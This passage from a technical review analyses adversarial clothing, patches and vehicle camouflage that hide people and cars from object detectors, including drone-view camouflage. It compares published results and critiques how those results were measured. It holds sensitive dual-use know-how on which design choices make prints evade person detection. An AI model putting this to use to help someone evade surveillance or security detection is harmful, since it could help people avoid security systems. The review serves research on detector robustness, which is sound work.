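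The printed shirt, trousers and hat hid the wearer from YOLOv3 in 86.2% of frames on average. Optimising the textures without the cloth simulator lowered the rate to 56.6%. In digital tests, the same change lowered it from 94.7% to 58.3%. Removing the printed hat lowered the physical rate to 61.7%, probably because the head is a strong cue for detectors.

Zhou and colleagues also counted the videos in which the detector never found the person. This happened in 39.6% of videos with the printed clothes, and in 2.1% without the cloth simulator. A system that needs to detect the wearer in only one frame can therefore still succeed when the detector misses a large share of frames. The one-minute UV-Attack videos ran at 30 frames per second, so at success rates of 80% to 84%, Faster R-CNN still found the wearer in roughly 290 to 360 frames.

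Neither UV-Attack nor VFACamou, a later diffusion-based method, simulates cloth. Zhou's results suggest that simulating cloth could improve diffusion-made prints too, but the gain may differ because their prints and detectors differ from Zhou's.

### Partly hidden wearers

A 3D body model reproduces some kinds of occlusion automatically. When a rendered arm crosses the chest, it covers the print there, so the optimiser has to find a pattern that works without the covered part. The model does not add a bag, a table or a passer-by in front of the wearer, but an attack could simulate these by randomly covering different parts of the person in each training image.

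AdvOcl, which Lu, Ma and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2024, is designed for partly hidden people. According to Wang and colleagues, who developed AdvTiles, AdvOcl uses a diffusion model's image manifold to produce patterns for everyday clothes. This manifold is the small set of pixel arrangements that look like ordinary pictures, which the model learns to approximate from its training data. Wang and colleagues add that AdvOcl was evaluated mainly in digital tests and that its patterns are hard to use in the physical world.

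### Matching the surroundings from a drone

*VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents clothing designed to hide people from drones. Diff-NAT is by a different group. Like UV-Attack, VFACamou renders a moving person with UV-Volume and takes the print from a diffusion model. The paper gives "trunk" as an example prompt, but it describes the diffusion step only briefly and does not include it in the equations.

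During optimisation, the program renders the person from all sides and at four sizes, from 30% to 45% of the original height. A pretrained network estimates the brightness, colour and main direction of the light in the background photograph, and the renderer lights the person to match. This avoids unrealistic training images, such as a brightly lit figure in a dull landscape.

A further loss pulls the print's colours towards a fixed palette of military colours such as jungle green, desert yellow and urban grey. The user weights these colours to suit the location, so the print matches a type of terrain rather than the particular photograph. Another term keeps the local contrast close to a chosen level, since good camouflage is neither uniform nor extremely busy.

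The detection loss depends on how well a box fits the person:

$$\mathcal{L}_{det} = \max_i\big[\text{IoU}_i \cdot \mathbb{1}(c_i > \tau)\cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{class}_i = \text{person})\big]$$

Each $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. At a threshold $\tau$ of 0.5, a person box with an overlap of 0.9 contributes 0.9 if its confidence $c_i$ is 0.55, and nothing if its confidence is 0.49. As printed, the threshold gives the optimiser no gradient for lowering the confidence, so it could only move the box away from the person. The actual program presumably uses a smoother version.

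Yan and colleagues tested eight detectors on rendered people in varied poses. The table compares their results with those they obtained for UV-Attack, at the same confidence and overlap thresholds as the UV-Attack table above. Higher percentages mean a stronger attack.

| Detector tested | VFACamou, optimised on Faster R-CNN | UV-Attack, optimised on Faster R-CNN | VFACamou, optimised on YOLOv8 | UV-Attack, optimised on YOLOv8 |
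|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 93.02% | 43.28% | 53.74% | 52.00% |
| Mask R-CNN | 95.60% | 52.42% | 78.72% | 72.02% |
| RetinaNet | 89.72% | 45.94% | 57.96% | 62.14% |
| FCOS | 95.60% | 62.18% | 68.46% | 70.06% |
| SSD | 78.40% | 48.66% | 57.14% | 60.86% |
| YOLOv3 | 40.32% | 11.86% | 24.56% | 35.88% |
| YOLOv8 | 66.10% | 36.96% | 66.86% | 58.36% |
| YOLOv9 | 56.34% | 5.08% | 13.64% | 21.90% |

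Yan and colleagues' conclusion that VFACamou consistently beats the older methods holds for prints optimised on Faster R-CNN but not for those optimised on YOLOv8, where UV-Attack is stronger on five of the eight detectors.

UV-Attack's 43.28% on Faster R-CNN is about half the 85.80% that Li's group reported on people from the same dataset. The size of the people may explain part of the gap, since UV-Attack was not designed for people this small. VFACamou's result fell from 93.02% to 58.96% when it was not trained at several sizes.

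Another result raises doubts about the older methods' scores in general. A patch made with the method of Thys and colleagues and optimised on Faster R-CNN succeeded in 2.70% of cases on that detector but in 47.78% on YOLOv8, although one would expect it to work better on the detector it was optimised on. YOLOv8 may have missed many of these people whatever they wore, but this is hard to check without a test with ordinary clothes. SSD missed at least 24% of the people with every print, including prints that had almost no effect on Faster R-CNN.

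For the physical test, a drone filmed one person in a printed top and trousers. Yan and colleagues plot success rates for five detectors but do not compare them with results for ordinary clothes or another attack. The simulation tested only cameras looking down by 2 to 18 degrees. At a horizontal distance of 20 metres, an 18-degree angle puts the drone about 6.5 metres above the person.

Yan and colleagues claim in their abstract that VFACamou also makes people harder for human observers to find, but they report no test with observers. Their evidence for a natural look is a computed colour similarity, which rose from 64.22% to 75.32% with the colour and contrast losses. They do not report how much these losses weaken the attack.

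### AdvTiles and the missing comparisons

AdvTiles, published in August 2026, builds camouflage from 76 small tiles without a diffusion model. The optimiser adjusts the shapes of the coloured areas in each tile and the arrangement of the tiles. Extra losses penalise mismatched edges between neighbouring tiles, so the cloth looks continuous. Wang and colleagues expect small, separately adjustable tiles to keep working when folds or objects hide part of the garment.

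Their main experiments do not test this. The program renders a person with 3D Gaussian splatting and varies the camera, lighting and background during optimisation, but the body's geometry and the folds in the clothing stay fixed. None of the reported comparisons places an object in front of the wearer.

They do test distance. The table shows attack success rates on rendered images.

| Print | 3.0 m | 4.5 m | 6.0 m | 7.5 m | 9.0 m |
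|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 16.8% | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% | 32.2% |
| AdvCaT | 65.2% | 40.8% | 42.0% | 33.5% | 29.1% |
| GAN patch (Hu's group) | 41.5% | 32.3% | 31.2% | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| AdvTiles | 95.9% | 94.4% | 93.0% | 71.8% | 60.8% |

The detector misses more people at a distance even when they wear random camouflage instead of an optimised print. Compared with random camouflage, AdvTiles raises the miss rate by about 79 percentage points at three metres but only 29 at nine metres, and AdvCaT does not raise it at nine metres.

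The tests of distance and viewing angle leave out the strongest versions of the older attacks, which cover the whole garment. When Wang and colleagues repeated each older patch over the whole garment in a separate test on YOLOv5, AdvTexture rose from 39.1% to 96.9% and AdvReal, a recent patch attack, from 72.5% to 97.2%, both close to AdvTiles at 97.5%. Testing only partial coverage is particularly unfair to AdvTexture, which was designed to cover a whole garment. It is also unclear whether the group optimised every older pattern again for YOLOv5.

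The covered versions differ in how they fool the detector. For every 100 people, the detector drew two or three correct boxes and about eight false ones with AdvTiles, and three correct boxes and about two false ones with the tiled AdvTexture. With the tiled AdvReal, it drew about 30 false boxes. Some of these may be badly fitting boxes around the wearer, in which case a security system would still report a person.

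In the physical test, Wang and colleagues filmed people from all sides wearing AdvTiles, AdvCaT or, as a control, ordinary camouflage. AdvTiles had a success rate above 90% at most angles, AdvCaT's rate varied widely, and ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

AdvTiles provides no direct evidence about diffusion-made prints, because the closest method in its comparisons is the 2021 GAN patch. The tiled diffusion patch did poorly in the UV-Attack tests, but Lin and colleagues had designed it as a single picture for the chest. In the tests for which they give distances, Li's group filmed UV-Attack clothes from no more than five metres away, whereas most of the decline in AdvTiles occurs beyond six metres.

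## How prompt, guidance and pattern change attack success

In the AdvTiles test, the detector missed almost a third of the people at nine metres even when they wore random camouflage. An attack's score therefore combines the effect of optimisation with the effect of any print, which hides or replaces part of a surface that the detector has learned to recognise. Measuring what a prompt, a guidance setting or a larger print adds requires knowing how much an unoptimised print reduces detection.

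### What a pattern does without optimisation

Four groups that use diffusion models also tested patterns they had not optimised. The table gives averages over all the detectors in each test. A lower mAP or AP, or a higher attack success rate (ASR), means a stronger attack.

| Test | No pattern | Random pattern | Unoptimised picture | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, mAP on nine detectors | 100 | 72.78 | 66.21 | 32.35 |
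| Li and colleagues (PG-ECAP), mAP on six | – | 66.96 | – | 27.09 |
| Wang and colleagues (BadPatch), ASR on eleven | – | 17.7% | 26.7% | 60.0% |
| Lyu and colleagues (CNCA), AP on six | 0.779 | 0.678 | – | 0.495 |

The optimised pattern in the first row is the patch that Lin and colleagues made against all nine detectors together. It lowers mAP by 67.65 points. A picture they generated but did not optimise lowers it by 33.79 points, so about half of the drop occurs without optimisation.

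The unoptimised picture accounts for a smaller share of the drop in mAP when a patch attacks the detector it was made for. The nine single-detector patches reduce their own detectors' mAP to an average of 21, and the unoptimised picture accounts for 43% of that drop. On the other eight detectors, mAP averages 46 and the picture accounts for 63% of the drop. Much of the apparent transfer between detectors is therefore the effect of wearing any large picture.

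BadPatch gives a similar result. Each patch succeeds in 60.0% of cases on its own detector and in 39.6% on the other ten, compared with 26.7% for the source picture. Wang and colleagues list no rate for people without a patch, so these figures also include people the detectors would have missed anyway.

How busy a patch looks does not seem to explain its effect on the detectors. In the PG-ECAP test, a plain grey patch (66.02) did about as well as random noise (66.96), and in the BadPatch test grey succeeded in 18.8% of cases and noise in 17.7%. An ordinary picture usually disturbs detectors somewhat more than noise does, but not always. YOLOv7-tiny did worse with the noise patch used by Lin and colleagues (mAP 48.81) than with their unoptimised picture (mAP 59.10).

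The patch's outline alone has a small effect on attack success. Wang and colleagues compared noise in a square with noise in an irregular shape of the same size, and the square was stronger, at 17.7% against 15.4%. BadPatch's cut-out figures are therefore at a slight disadvantage.

For cars, the random pattern achieves 36% of CNCA's effect overall, ranging from 25% on YOLOF to 49% on Deformable DETR. Lyu and colleagues did not test an unoptimised Stable Diffusion image, which would be the better control because it would show the prompt's effect without the detector's gradient.

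The share of the drop in mAP that covering can explain shrinks as the optimised patch gets stronger. On YOLOv5, PG-ECAP lowered mAP from 91.5 to 16.00. A grey patch lowered it only to 79.95, which is 15% of PG-ECAP's drop.

Where the pattern sits may also matter. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), which does not use a diffusion model, tested unoptimised camouflage in several colour palettes and found almost identical AP for each. The detector did much better when the pattern was part of a rendered person's clothes than when it was a patch pasted onto a photograph. One suggested reason is that a pasted patch covers the edges of objects, while printed cloth leaves the outline intact. The two tests also used different sets of images, so the comparison is only suggestive.

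Results for whole garments fit this explanation. A random print performed poorly in the UV-Attack test with recorded movements, and ordinary random camouflage had a 0% success rate in the AdvCaT test. But these tests measured success rates instead of AP, which may explain part of the contrast.

### Do some prompts attack better than others?

*AngleRoCL* (2025) formalises the patch in a prompt-only attack as the generator's output for a text. When the detector's gradient also shapes the picture, the prompt could matter much less, because the optimiser can compensate for a poor start. Miao and colleagues assume that every subject has pictures that make detectors fail, but even if that is true, an optimiser may find them more easily for some prompts than for others.

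Lyu and colleagues made CNCA textures from six prompts and tested them on YOLOv3, the detector used to optimise them. YOLOv3 has an AP of 0.712 on normal paint.

| Prompt | Kind | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow black graffiti | Abstract | 0.479 |
| Colourful camouflage | Abstract | 0.485 |
| Colourful graffiti | Abstract | 0.508 |
| Snake texture | Natural object | 0.486 |
| Colourful balls | Natural object | 0.516 |
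| Zebra stripes | Natural object | 0.561 |

They conclude that prompts for natural objects tend to give weaker attacks, by about 0.03. The averages are 0.521 for natural objects and 0.491 for abstract designs. But without zebra stripes, the natural prompts average 0.501 and the difference shrinks to 0.010. The snake texture is also stronger than the colourful graffiti. It is not obvious why coloured balls count as a natural object.

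The evidence that the kind of prompt matters is weak. There are ten ways to split six prompts into two groups of three, and two of them give a gap at least this large. If the kind of prompt made no difference, a gap this large would therefore appear about one time in five.

Lyu and colleagues also report only one texture per prompt. Different starting noise might give a different AP, so without repeated runs it is impossible to tell how much of the 0.082 difference between the best and worst prompts comes from the wording. They also had to tune the limit on the adversarial feature by hand for each prompt, so the textures differ in more than wording.

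Lin and colleagues say that nearly any prompt gives a usable patch as long as it guides the picture throughout the optimisation. Their examples are a cat with an mAP of 16.89 on YOLOv2, a princess with 24.47 on YOLOv4, and a car and a dog with 7.75 and 8.45 on YOLOv4-tiny. Only the car and the dog have scores for the same detector, and a difference of 0.70 between two single patches means little. The two prompts also appear to differ in more than the subject, since only the dog prompt asks for a clean background.

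The patches in the main comparison scored 11.62 on YOLOv2 and 14.47 on YOLOv4. The cat patch was 5 points weaker and the princess patch 10 points weaker. This suggests that the subject can affect attack success more than the car and dog patches imply, though different starting pictures could also explain the differences.

Li and colleagues report only the average mAP (19.9) for PG-ECAP's desert and ocean prompts, so one may have been as strong as the leaf prompt (16.00) and the other clearly weaker.

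UV-Attack includes far more prompts than any of these tests but reports the least about how their results differ. Li and colleagues used the 79 COCO class names other than "person" as prompts and averaged the success rates so that no single prompt would bias the result, but they do not report how widely the rates varied. In a separate comparison of training curves, the loss fell at slightly different speeds for different prompts but always reached a fairly low value. UV-Attack also runs without classifier-free guidance, so its images follow the prompt less closely and the choice of prompt probably matters less than in other attacks.

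The largest reported difference was in the Diff-NAT tests with fixed prompts, where AP was 24.24 with one prompt and 60.11 with another. The success of the 2021 GAN patches also varied by subject, but these tests don't establish a general rule for choosing a good prompt or subject.

### Looser limits do not always give stronger attacks

Most of these methods limit how far the optimiser can move from an ordinary picture. Lyu and colleagues call the resulting trade-off between naturalness and attack strength inevitable, because requiring naturalness reduces the range of textures available to the optimiser. They tested this with the prompt "yellow black graffiti" by varying $\tau$, the maximum value allowed for any entry of CNCA's adversarial feature.

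| Limit $\tau$ | AP on YOLOv3 | Naturalness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.606 | 4.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.449 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 0.479 | 3.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.481 | 1.46 |
| None | 0.520 | 1.71 |

Loosening the limit from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the attack much stronger and the texture less natural, as expected. Beyond 0.5, AP rises again, so the attack weakens, while the texture mostly looks even less natural. The version at 0.5 is better than the three looser ones in both attack strength and naturalness. However, the paper's text describes the attack as improving when the limit loosens.

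The argument about fewer textures is correct for the best texture that exists. Every feature that the tighter limit allows is also allowed under the looser one, so

$$\min_{|F_i|\le 1}\mathcal{L}_{adv} \;\le\; \min_{|F_i|\le 0.5}\mathcal{L}_{adv}$$

Only an imperfect optimiser can end with a higher loss at the looser limit. This one is imperfect because it starts from one point and stops after five passes through the data. Large feature values may also take Stable Diffusion outside the range of inputs it was trained on, where small changes to the feature have erratic effects on the picture. The result may also be due to chance, since there is only one texture for each limit.

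The naturalness scores appear to be average ranks, as the paper's text calls them, rather than ratings. The five scores add up to 14.83, close to the total of 15 for ranks from 1 to 5. They only compare the versions with one another, so they can't be compared with the rating of 2.84 that CNCA received in the other survey. Participants also had to consider how well each texture matched the prompt, so a low rank may partly reflect a missing motif.

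The "yellow black graffiti" texture in the comparison of six prompts has the same AP as the version with $\tau = 1$ in this test, so it is presumably the same texture. Changing the limit to 0.5 would have lowered its AP by 0.030, as much as the supposed gap between natural and abstract prompts.

BadPatch shows a more regular trade-off between attack success and likeness to the source picture. Wang and colleagues can run the attack a second time with the finished patch as the new source picture. The limit then applies to the distance from that patch, so the result can move further from the original picture than one run allows. Across four detectors, the second run raised the success rate by an average of 3.1 percentage points and lowered the patches' similarity to a written description of the source picture, measured with CLIP, by an average of 9.6 points. For Faster R-CNN, the success rate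 rose by only 1.2 points, while similarity fell by 12.1. The main BadPatch results use two runs, so they include this loss of likeness.

Both of PG-ECAP's alignment penalties trade attack strength for alignment, but Li and colleagues lowered the two weights together, so their test does not show which penalty weakens the attack more.

Removing a constraint can make a patch look less natural without strengthening the attack. Lin and colleagues made one patch using the prompt only for the initial picture, not during the updates. It lost its natural look, but its mAP of 8.21 on YOLOv4-tiny was nearly the same as the 8.45 for the dog patch with its prompt. Several tests do show a trade-off between naturalness and attack strength, but it does not apply to every setting, and some settings are worse on both measures.

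### Why UV-Attack works better without guidance

Li and colleagues found that UV-Attack lowered mAP more without classifier-free guidance than with it, both on Faster R-CNN, the detector they had optimised against, and on the black-box detectors.

They attribute this to truncation: guidance keeps the latents in regions of high probability, which improves the picture but leaves the optimiser less room. A formula makes the effect easier to see. Guidance with scale $w$ acts roughly as if the generator drew pictures $x$ with probability

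$$\tilde p(x) \;\propto\; p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^{w}$$

where $p(x)$ is how common a picture is and $p(c \mid x)$ is how well the prompt $c$ fits it. Take two equally common pictures, one of which fits the word "dog" half as well as the other. With guidance switched off, $w$ is 1, and the generator draws the poorer fit half as often. At the usual scale of 7.5, it draws it $0.5^{7.5}$ times as often, or about once for every 180 of the better fit. If the pictures that best fool a detector tend to be slightly odd dogs, guidance makes them much harder to reach.

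"Horse" was the one prompt for which the loss started lower with guidance than without it. Li and colleagues think that guidance gave the optimiser a better starting picture. Later the loss without guidance fell faster and ended lower, as it did with "dog". The early difference would therefore matter mainly for an attack with very few optimisation steps.

Guidance weakens UV-Attack, but the guided version still transferred better than DAP, the 2024 person patch, to RetinaNet, SSD and DETR. The two transferred about equally well to YOLOv3 and FCOS.

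UV-Attack compares guidance only with no guidance, so its test does not show whether a moderate scale such as 2 or 3 would keep most of the attack's strength and produce a better picture. No other group has repeated the comparison. PG-ECAP and BadPatch both use a guidance scale of 7.5. Lin and colleagues tried every whole number from 1 to 20, but only to see whether stronger guidance makes patches look more natural.

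### Covered area and complexity

UV-Attack can print on chosen parts of the body, so Li and colleagues could directly measure the effect of coverage. The table shows attack success rates.

| Printed area | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper body | 23.26% | 41.16% |
| Upper body and arms | 47.38% | 64.67% |
| Upper body and thighs | 56.39% | 66.93% |
| Upper body, arms and thighs | 84.35% | 87.68% |

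On Faster R-CNN, printed arms add 24 percentage points to attack success and printed thighs add 33. Together they add 61, slightly more than the sum. On YOLOv3, they add 24 and 26 points separately and 47 together. Each area therefore adds about as much whether or not the other is printed, with little sign of diminishing returns up to this size.

The test did not include an unoptimised print on the same areas, so it cannot separate the effect of adding more pattern from the effect of hiding more of the ordinary clothing. Random prints on whole garments performed poorly, which suggests that the pattern matters more. Other tests, including those of DAS on a whole car and AdvTexture on a whole garment, also indicate that coverage is important.

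Li and colleagues also suggest that complex pictures make more effective attacks than simple ones. They measured complexity by total variation, which rose quickly during optimisation and then levelled off, while mAP kept falling. In one example, the loss stayed high while the picture was simple and dropped once it became more complex.

This is weak evidence that complexity is a cause. mAP later fell without any further rise in total variation, and the optimiser's progress could explain both the earlier rise and the later fall. Random noise has very high total variation, but in tests by Lin and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues it was a weaker attack on average than the unoptimised picture. In the Voronoi study, the most effective optimised pattern used the "Sahara" palette, which has the least varied colours. An adversarial pattern may need some complexity, but adding random detail does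 not create one.

### What a sound prompt experiment would need

Several groups have independently found that an unoptimised pattern already weakens detection, that optimising the pattern weakens detection much further, and that printing it over a larger area strengthens the attack. Only one group's work supports switching off guidance to improve the attack. Results from more than one method suggest that attack success depends on the prompt, but the evidence that abstract prompts work better than natural ones comes from six car textures.

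To test that claim, researchers would have to choose and categorise the prompts before seeing any results. All prompts should follow the same template, so that only the subject changes, and each should have several runs from different starting noise. The spread between runs would show how large a difference between prompts must be to distinguish it from random variation. Testing an unoptimised picture from every run on the same photographs would separate the effect of the subject from what the optimiser adds.

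The limits and the guidance scale need as much care as the prompt, because CNCA's results changed more with $\tau$ than with the prompt. Researchers could fix these settings for all prompts or tune them by one rule on separate images. They could also have people rate the same pictures to see whether a more successful prompt had merely produced a less natural one, and test other detectors to see whether the prompt's advantage transfers.

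If prompts vary as much as CNCA's six do, a rough calculation suggests that about 15 prompts of each kind are also needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.03 in AP. UV-Attack already uses more than that in total, with 79 class names that include ten animals and eight vehicles. Success rates for each name would allow a first comparison between subjects, but with guidance switched off, the comparison might underestimate how much the prompt matters in other attacks.

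## How the attacks are tested on screen and in print

A patch's score also depends on who tests it and how. Three groups have tested the 2021 GAN patch and the 2023 diffusion patch on INRIA photographs. Both patches were made for YOLOv4-tiny, and the table shows their AP or mAP on that detector. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Tested by | GAN patch | Diffusion patch |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 8.67 | 8.45 |
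| Wang and colleagues (BadPatch) | 13.7 | 15.6 |
| Yan and colleagues (Diff-NAT) | 23.70 | 23.15 |

The two patches score less than two points apart in each test, but the same patch's score differs by up to 15 points between tests. Image size may partly explain the difference between tests, since Lin's group shrank the photographs to 416 by 416 pixels and Wang's group used 640 by 640.

Such differences make it risky to borrow an older method's score from another paper. The GAN patch's 8.67 in the table matches, to two decimals, the figure Hu's group published in 2021, so Lin's group probably either copied it or ran the same patch with the same code. Yan's group tested the GAN patch again and found Diff-NAT 14 points stronger on this detector. If they had instead compared Diff-NAT's score of 9.64 with the published 8.67, Diff-NAT would have looked slightly weaker than the older patch.

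### Pasting patches onto photographs

Most groups first test a person patch by pasting it onto photographs, usually those of the INRIA dataset.

Wang and colleagues consider INRIA's scenes relatively simple. They also pasted their patches onto 569 photographs from MPII, 729 from COCO and 1,000 high-resolution pictures from the web. One BadPatch patch had an attack success rate of 79.1% on INRIA, 75.9% on MPII, 67.8% on COCO and 85.8% on the web pictures. (The text names YOLOv4 as the detector, but the INRIA figures match those for YOLOv4-tiny.) The success rate on one dataset can therefore differ by ten points or more from the rate on other photographs, even when nothing else changes.

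Pasting takes little effort, and every method can be tested on exactly the same people and backgrounds. But the pasted patch is flat, faces the camera and has the colours of the original file. A real shirt has creases and shadows, the printer changes the patch's colours, and the camera adds blur and compression. The program may also paste the patch over an arm or a bag that would hide part of a real print. Simulating some of these effects removed most of the 2021 GAN patch's strength.

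### The detector's own output as ground truth

Lin and colleagues treat the detector's output on the unaltered photographs as the correct locations of the people, which can make a patch look stronger than it would if the photographs had been labeled by hand.

Suppose a photograph shows four people and the detector finds three of them. After the program adds the patches, it finds only one. The share of people found falls from 75% to 25% when measured against human labels, a drop of 50 percentage points. If the detector's own output on the original photograph is used instead, the share falls from 100% to 33%, a drop of 67 points. This second measure excludes the fourth person, so if the detector finds that person in the patched photograph, the new box counts as a false positive.

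Because every detector starts at 100%, the scores also don't show how accurate each one was before the attack. A detector that finds only large, clearly visible people is tested only on those people, who are easier to find again. If a detector mistakes a statue for a person, a patch that removes this false box counts as a success.

The same approach doesn't work for footage of a printed shirt, because there is no copy of each frame without the shirt. Someone has to label the people, or another detector has to find them.

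### Rendering cars and people

Researchers usually test vehicle textures in CARLA, a driving simulator. It provides the car's exact position and can show the car in the same place with different paint, which gives a nearly perfect control. Lyu and colleagues used 40,960 simulator images to make the CNCA texture and tested it on another 8,192. They applied the older textures to the same car model, an Audi E-Tron.

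Although the test uses 8,192 images, they all show one model of car, in the same weather as the images used for optimisation. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, separated the optimisation and test images by location instead. They put a car in 80 locations across eight simulated cities, optimised their texture on images from 72 locations and tested it on 704 images from the other eight locations. Their method, PAV-Camou, does not use a diffusion model, but its tests raise the same questions.

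Liu's group left out steep views from above. The detector used in two earlier studies became much less accurate when the camera was more than 45 degrees above the horizontal, and sometimes identified an ordinary car as a mobile phone with a confidence above 0.9. Leaving out these views avoids crediting the camouflage with the detector's own failures. However, the test therefore provides little evidence about cameras on drones or tall buildings.

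The UV-Attack test by Li and colleagues places rendered people on photographs, so it covers changes in posture that a flat patch test leaves out. However, the same renderer produces the images for both optimisation and testing. If it draws creases or light incorrectly, the optimiser can exploit the error, and only a test with a printed version of the texture can reveal it.

### What the printed tests covered

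The table compares the printed tests of four diffusion-based methods. A dash means that the paper's main text gives no details.

| | Diffusion patch (Lin and colleagues) | BadPatch | UV-Attack | CNCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | T-shirt | T-shirts | Long-sleeved top and trousers | Model car |
| Size | 40 × 30 cm patch | – | Whole garments | 1:12 scale |
| Sample | 2 people | 20 people, 1,131 photographs | 9 videos | 96 photographs of each car |
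| Distance | About 2 m | – | 1–5 m in six videos | Varied |
| Angles | Wearers moved back and forth and sideways | – | Varied views and poses | Varied height and direction |
| Light | Indoors and outdoors | Indoors and outdoors | Indoors, and outdoors at 10 am, 2 pm and 6 pm | – |
| Detectors | YOLOv4-tiny | YOLOv5s | Faster R-CNN and at least six others | YOLOv3 and four others |
| Metric | mAP | Detection at several confidence thresholds | Share of frames missed | AP |
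| Comparison | GAN patch in two scenes | – | AdvCaT clothes | Normal paint |

These tests differ in almost every row of the table, so the methods cannot be ranked by their scores. The outdoor tests of the DiffSign road-sign posters covered a much wider range of distances and lighting conditions.

Lyu and colleagues write that they printed five kinds of camouflage for their model cars, but their description of the test mentions only two cars, and they report results only for normal paint and CNCA.

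A scale model can be photographed cheaply from all sides. In a photo taken from one metre away, a 1:12 model appears about the same size as a real car 12 metres away. Tests on a model do not reproduce the reflections and dirt on a real road, or the problems of covering a full-size car, such as joining large printed sheets.

Tests need controls because detectors also miss unaltered objects. Liu and colleagues filmed a 1:20 scale model car on a turntable and measured the share of frames in which each detector found it. DINO, a recent transformer-based detector, found the car in 58.0% of frames with its original paint, 45.5% with a random texture and 12.5% with their camouflage. The camouflage doesn't account for all of the 87.5% of frames in which DINO missed the car, because DINO also missed it in 42.0% of frames with the original paint. A random texture doesn't always make the car harder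 to detect. SSD found it in 95.5% of frames with the random texture and 84.1% with the original paint.

### A stronger design for clothing

*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough clothing test in this group. The clothes carry printed colours and pieces of aluminium film to disturb both ordinary and heat-sensing cameras. The study did not use a diffusion model, so it is useful here only for its test design.

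Five volunteers appeared in groups of two to four, wearing the adversarial clothes, ordinary clothes or clothes with a random pattern, or holding a rival patch called UAP. A phone and a thermal camera filmed them from all sides at distances of 2 to 15 metres, indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall. Zhu's group recorded 116 videos and took one pair of visible and thermal images per second, for a total of 5,220 pairs.

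YOLOv11 also processed the visible images alone, the setup closest to the other tests. The table shows how often it missed the person at a confidence threshold of 0.6.

| Worn or held | Rendered people | Filmed people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| Random pattern | 0.2% | 8.8% |
| Rival patch (UAP) | 2.8% | 21.0% |
| Adversarial clothes | 98.8% | 61.2% |

The random pattern had no more effect than ordinary clothes, so most of the result comes from the optimised pattern. The optimised pattern raised the miss rate by 98 percentage points on screen and 52 on film compared with ordinary clothes. Without this comparison, the filmed effect would appear to be 61 points.

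Five people are too few to represent many body shapes. The table also averages over all distances and angles, so a pattern that fails at 15 metres could still score well. The comparison with UAP is uneven because a hand-held patch covers much less of the body than a shirt and trousers.

None of the four diffusion-based studies in the table of printed tests combines all these conditions. An equivalent test of a diffusion-made print would also need a control garment printed with an unoptimised image from the same prompt.

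### Thousands of frames, few independent tests

Video quickly produces large samples, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The turntable in Liu's test took about 28 seconds for a full turn, so at 30 frames per second the car turned less than half a degree between frames. Liu's group seems to have scored only some of the frames, since all of their percentages fit a total of 88.

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much independent information such a sample contains:

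$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of frames, $m$ is the number of frames per video, and $\rho$ measures how similar the results within one video are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The three one-minute videos of UV-Attack clothes contain about 5,400 frames. If $\rho$ is 0.5, those frames are equivalent to only about six independent observations. Using one frame per second would leave 180 frames, still equivalent to about six. With the same $\rho$, the 116 videos by Zhu's group are equivalent to about 227, but this is an overestimate because the same five people appear throughout.

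The value of 0.5 is only an example, but with any substantial correlation, filming more people in more places adds far more information than extracting more frames. A fair comparison of two prints would also report the result for each person and video, so that readers can see how much it varies.

### Thresholds can change the ranking

Badly fitting boxes can inflate success rates at an overlap threshold of 0.5, as the AdvCaT tests showed. Li and colleagues also criticise this threshold, and they tested attacks on rendered people at several thresholds. Against Faster R-CNN, AdvTexture's success rate rose from 1.50% at a threshold of 0.01 to 17.90% at 0.5. UV-Attack's rose only from 85.65% to 92.75%, so in nearly all of its successes the detector missed the person instead of drawing a badly fitting box.

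The 92.7% in their abstract is for a threshold of 0.5, which they also used to test printed clothes on several detectors. When they varied the confidence threshold in that test, the results for Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and Deformable DETR stayed fairly stable, while those for RetinaNet, FCOS and YOLOv8 changed more.

The choice between AP and attack success rate can also reverse a ranking. Wang and colleagues also tested T-SEA, a conspicuous patch designed to transfer between detectors. On INRIA, the GAN patch had a much higher success rate than T-SEA (78.9% versus 56.8%), but T-SEA lowered AP slightly further (to 12.2 versus 13.7). This may be because T-SEA causes more false boxes, which reduce AP but do not affect the success rate. Reporting both measures, with the success rate at several thresholds, would make such differences visible.

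### AdvT-shirt-1K

Printing shirts and finding volunteers takes time, so a shared set of photographs is useful. Wang and colleagues built one, called AdvT-shirt-1K, from nine BadPatch designs. With 20 participants, they took 1,131 photographs in places such as a laboratory, a cafeteria, a subway station and a shopping mall. Some show one person and others show groups of more than ten. Bounding boxes mark the people and the patches.

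Researchers can run a new detector on these photographs and count how many of the marked people it misses. They can also use the patch boxes to train and test programs that look for adversarial prints. Because the photographs stay the same, differences in the results come from the detector or the defence, not from the weather or the wearer's posture.

The dataset cannot be used to test a new attack, since that would require new shirts. All nine designs come from one method, and a program trained on some of the photographs might memorise those designs, so it should be tested on designs it has not seen. Wang's group revised BadPatch several times during the six months it took to collect and label the photographs, so the shirts may not all represent the final method. The group does not describe a matching set of photographs of people in ordinary shirts, which would show how many people a detector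 misses without the attack.

### Measuring a natural look

Studies use the word "natural" for several different measurements. Lin and colleagues used yes-or-no votes, paired choices and rankings of three pictures, and some participants ranked a generated patch above a real photograph. Lyu and colleagues ran a rating survey that presented the methods in random order and showed the cars from the same angles.

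Ratings in Lyu's survey varied widely between participants, with CNCA averaging 2.84 with a spread of 1.09 (presumably the standard deviation). With 45 participants, this gives a standard error of about 0.16, so CNCA's lead of at least 0.73 over the older textures is unlikely to be due to chance. But the survey included only one texture from each method, so even with more participants it could not show whether another CNCA texture would do as well.

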